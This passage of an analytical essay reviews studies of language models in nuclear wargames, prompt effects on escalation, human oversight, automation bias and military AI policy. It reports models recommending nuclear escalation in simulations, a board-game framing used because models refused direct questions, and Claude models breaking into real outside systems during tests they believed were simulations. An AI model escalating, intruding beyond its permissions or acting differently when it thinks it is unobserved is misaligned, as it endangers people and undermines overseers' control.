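Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models provide data about models and little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are right, but Rickards's claim is about machines, so data about models is relevant to it. Their explanation for the escalation even supports him. They suggest that models learn from books on nuclear strategy, which dwell on threats, and from public statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use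 nuclear weapons. Strategists have written much less about backing down. They offer this explanation as a plausible guess, and Payne's games can't confirm it.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models had to recommend one option from a short list, with no opponent and no score. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

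Part of the gap between this and Payne's 95 percent arises because his figure is per game, and each game contained about 31 choices across both players. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap presumably comes from the models, the rules and the back-and-forth with an opponent, though nobody has separated their effects.

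Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A human adviser who was this inconsistent about the same case would be dismissed. These results fit poorly with Rickards's expectation that a machine will follow a consistent logic of escalation.

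*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found still wider differences between models by testing a single move. The model advises a country that can destroy a defenseless rival without any risk of retaliation, and the prompt says its leaders expect it to win. In the version where the country is already winning comfortably, so that a strike is pointless, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in 30 English-language runs, while GPT-5.2 launched in all 30. GPT-5.2 was very passive in Payne's open-ended games, but Touchent's move is the last of ten rounds, so the deadline may again have made it more aggressive.

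### Would people have done better?

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study behind much of this work, also had no human players. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model ran eight countries for 14 days. All five models tested showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

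The best direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

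On the rest, the differences had no consistent direction. All three models were more likely than the experts to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon do the targeting. Payne cites this study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people, which overstates the results.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated teams' discussions, and making every player a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did. If restraint sometimes depends on one team member objecting, a model that simulates the whole team may lose that restraint.

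These are old models, and the game had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios and say future work should collect them. So nobody yet knows whether current models are more willing than experts to use nuclear weapons in the same crisis, which is the comparison Rickards's argument depends on.

### Telling the model to calm down

How much a model escalates also depends on its instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to think privately about de-escalation strategies before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and nuclear actions fell to zero. Reducing the randomness of the model's output, without any new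 instructions, cut the score by up to 48 percent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Ten runs per setting of one small model are weak support for that conclusion. The game also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored well.

Small changes to the prompt can also make a model escalate more. When Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 8 percentage points. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The first priority was to protect American lives, which may explain the increase. In Touchent's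 test with an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese.

This counts against the idea that machines have a built-in drive to escalate. But it isn't very reassuring, because the briefing in a real crisis would probably be full of deadlines and talk of national survival.

### Do the models know it's a game?

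The models may recognize the scenario as a game and play it the way people play Risk. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked outright about a nuclear strike, so the framing changes what they do. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioned a simulation. The models still escalated, though the countries were named after colors, a fairly strong hint that the scenario was invented.

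But a model can also mistake a real situation for a game. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests they were told were simulations, and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that escalates because it thinks a crisis is only an exercise might therefore also escalate in a real crisis.

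## Are governments giving AI a part in these decisions, and does keeping a human in charge work?

In December 2024 Rickards told The James Altucher Show that governments are already handing nuclear decisions to AI, and that "the Chinese are doing it". He gave no evidence. No government has said that it lets software order a launch, and several have promised to keep humans in charge of that decision. Governments are much more willing to use AI for early warning and analysis, uses that Rickards accepts.

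### Who may order a launch

The most direct answer to the claim about China is *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay by Peter W. Singer, who writes on military technology. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned using AI for nuclear decisions. That is fairly weak evidence, since China would probably keep such a contract secret. But only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a Chinese launch. Singer argues that Chinese leaders want AI that follows their orders, and that letting AI order a launch would give away a power they guard closely.

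In the United States, Congress addressed AI in nuclear command and control in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the country's first policy on the subject. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications. It also sets a US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

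Under section 1638, a person has to act before a weapon fires, and silence doesn't count as consent. But the section is a statement of policy, with no penalties or inspections. It also doesn't cover how the president reaches the decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, the president believed the report and officers then turned the keys, the requirement for human action would still be met.

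Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had also agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. They did not define "control" or set up any way to check it. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, pledging to keep human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. The word "informing" covers the false report that section 1638 misses, but the three governments did not explain how much of an analyst's work AI could do before humans lost control of it.

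Congress may pass a firmer law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. The act's contents were still not settled on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add robust limits.

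Governments have found less agreement at the United Nations. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Well over 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A nuclear power can accept the principle of human control and still not want other countries to supervise its command system.

### Would a leader ever want to delegate?

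Singer thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered handing the decision to AI. Politicians usually trust their own judgment. Nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train a system on, and an enemy would try to manipulate its inputs. Militaries also have little reason to automate the decision. AI helps armies repeatedly find and hit moving targets, but nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance.

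Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, made the opposite case in a 2019 article for War on the Rocks and returned to it in 2024. They argued that new hypersonic and cruise missiles could arrive before a president has time to detect the attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. An enemy who believed this might hope to destroy the American leadership before it could respond. Lowther and McGiffin therefore suggested that the United States might need an AI system that detects an attack and directs the forces by itself, following responses chosen in advance.

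This partly gets around Singer's point about politicians' confidence. The president would still make the decision, but months or years in advance. But somebody has to foresee the situation, and perhaps nobody foresaw one like Petrov's. Missile submarines at sea also reduce the need for haste, since they could survive an attack and retaliate hours later if someone with authority was alive to give the order.

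The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, went into service in 1985. By most accounts it worked as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether its links to the high command still worked.
3. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
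4. If those officers chose to act, they fired special rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service.

Perimeter complicates every position in this argument. Soviet leaders delegated a consequential decision, which goes against Singer's view that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to do so, though they gave it to people. Perimeter also fits poorly with Rickards's theory that automation drives escalation. It waited for actual explosions, and a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Lowther and McGiffin can cite it as a precedent, but the shrinking warning time they describe favors a machine that acts before anything has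 landed, when the evidence is much worse.

The type of software matters too. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) contrasts rules-based systems, which give the same answer every time because they follow the same rules, with neural networks, which recognize patterns in ways that people struggle to understand. An engineer could write out Perimeter's short list of conditions and test each one, but nobody could do that for whatever leads a language model to report that an attack has begun.

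### Would a general overrule the machine?

Rickards's answer to Altucher was "probably none". Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* reports a similar fear among some deterrence specialists. They worry about a "slippery slope" that ends either with AI in control of the weapons or with leaders so reliant on its guidance that they follow its instruction to launch.

Singer replies that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment, and compares the choice to nominating a Supreme Court justice. But a president usually has opinions about judges, and has no opinion about whether a dot over the Arctic is a missile until somebody supplies one. The president may therefore have no judgment of their own for the machine's advice to contradict.

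Officers' deference to a machine can cancel the benefit of fewer false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an early-warning system raises one false alarm a year and officers catch 95 percent of them. On average, they miss one every 20 years. Engineers then replace it with a system that raises a tenth as many false alarms, but officers trust it so much that they catch only half. They still miss one every 20 years, so the new system is no safer. If Rickards is right and they catch none, they miss one every ten years.

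Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Few experiments on it use a national-security task. In one, published in 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with suggestions from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for wrong answers, so the experiment is better evidence of who is prone to the bias than of how a general would behave.

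An older experiment gives a better idea of the size of the problem, and suggests that a computer aid can greatly weaken human oversight without eliminating it. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. Some students also followed the aid's bad advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

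### The Patriot shootings

The 2003 Iraq war tested human control of the Patriot, an American air-defense system whose computers track and classify incoming objects. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from it. The battery's operators were in the loop and fired. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

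British investigators found that the crew in the Tornado case had trained to recognize threats but had much less practice at spotting false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. A crew with that training and that trust in the software can approve a shot without using its own judgment.

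Keeping a human in charge does not by itself prevent mistakes. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ramos commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but he argues strongly that a person should still make the decision.

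In both his case and the Patriot's, the weak point was that the person deciding had no independent evidence to the contrary. In 1983, Soviet radar could confirm or refute satellite reports. If the same AI system processed both the satellite and the radar data, an officer would see two confirmations that might come from a single mistake. Keeping at least one source of warning outside the AI system would probably help more than having a second officer watch the same screen.

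Officers also need time to use the evidence. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, according to AI Frontiers. That is about one every four minutes. Many people shared the work, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, but approval could easily become routine at that pace. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates has called on nuclear states to allow more time for decisions and strengthen human control.

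The laureates also want at least two people involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, a two-person rule already covers the crews who handle and launch them, but the president can order their use without anyone's consent. Officers who doubt the AI's warning can say so, and they should practice this in exercises where the warning is false, but whether it changes anything depends on the president. Perroots's advice in 1983 mattered because his commander asked for it and listened.

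All this weakens the case for Rickards's remedy but doesn't refute it. Keeping AI "on the side" still prevents a machine from launching nuclear weapons by itself, but the risk that officers will defer to the AI grows as it improves and they see it make fewer mistakes.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have gone much further in delegating the use of conventional force to machines. US policy is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, the Federation of American Scientists reported when the directive came out. It does not ban such weapons. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office in charge of the revision before his experiment with Kahn appeared. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development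 of any particular weapon system".

Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that this doesn't require manual control. A person can assess the battlefield and decide to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but since the fiscal 2026 NDAA, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

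Pressure for speed is growing. In a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". On 5 June, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners want it operating by October 2027 and intend to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

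The Senate committee's draft act also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. But the Arms Control Association lists safeguards in the draft that are more concrete than anything in section 1638. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how systems select targets, and a central register of failures and near-misses. Such a register would be valuable for nuclear warning systems too, since most of what outsiders know about them comes from a few famous alarms.

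A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the question of who sets the limits on military use of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted the freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose and responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

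Trump's June memorandum sides with the Pentagon on the general question. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies must write contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A reasonable argument for this is that a military can't depend on software that a supplier might switch off during a war. But the policy removes one of the few outside parties that could refuse, and leaves commanders, the White House and Congress to set the limits.

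### Why the nuclear rule is easier

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The current group of government experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The convention operates by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the states also do not share a definition of the weapons.

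In December 2024, 166 states in the General Assembly backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. The nuclear resolution received less support a year later, but the nuclear rule has wider acceptance among the states that own the weapons, whose support matters most. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and if Singer is right about their leaders, they would give up almost nothing by promising to keep launch decisions human. States would give up a good deal by banning autonomous drones, because drones that find their own targets keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Dozens of countries can build or buy such drones. It is also harder to separate banned drones from permitted ones, because a drone that needs a person's approval may need only a software change to work without it.

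A conventional war fought at machine speed could still become a nuclear one, even if humans make every launch decision. James Johnson, in the book that Arms Control Today reviewed, warns that AI could help conventional weapons find and destroy nuclear forces. Suppose that drones hunting for ordinary missile launchers destroy a few that carry nuclear warheads. The drones' owner may regard this as an accident, but the other side sees its deterrent disappearing and has to decide whether to use the rest before losing them. A RAND specialist quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018) similarly said that AI could give "itchier trigger fingers" to leaders who expect to lose if they hesitate.

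Singer sees three such dangers, and thinks they deserve the attention that now goes to machines launching missiles. One is an arms race in which each side fears that falling behind in AI would be permanent. Another is misperception, through deepfakes, faulty analysis or ignorance of what the other side's AI can do. The third is that leaders will have less time to decide. Singer estimates that they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, and that maneuvering hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. The lower estimate may be too pessimistic for long-range weapons, because satellites can detect the heat of the rockets that launch them. But leaders can't use the satellites to work out where a maneuvering weapon will land, so they might know early that one was coming and learn very late whether it was aimed at them.

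Singer would therefore prioritize limits on hypersonic weapons over further pledges about AI and launch authority. Lowther and McGiffin see the same loss of time but propose automating the response. Limits would be safer if the nuclear powers could agree on them, but each would have to give up a weapon it has already built, a much harder promise than the one Biden and Xi made in Peru.
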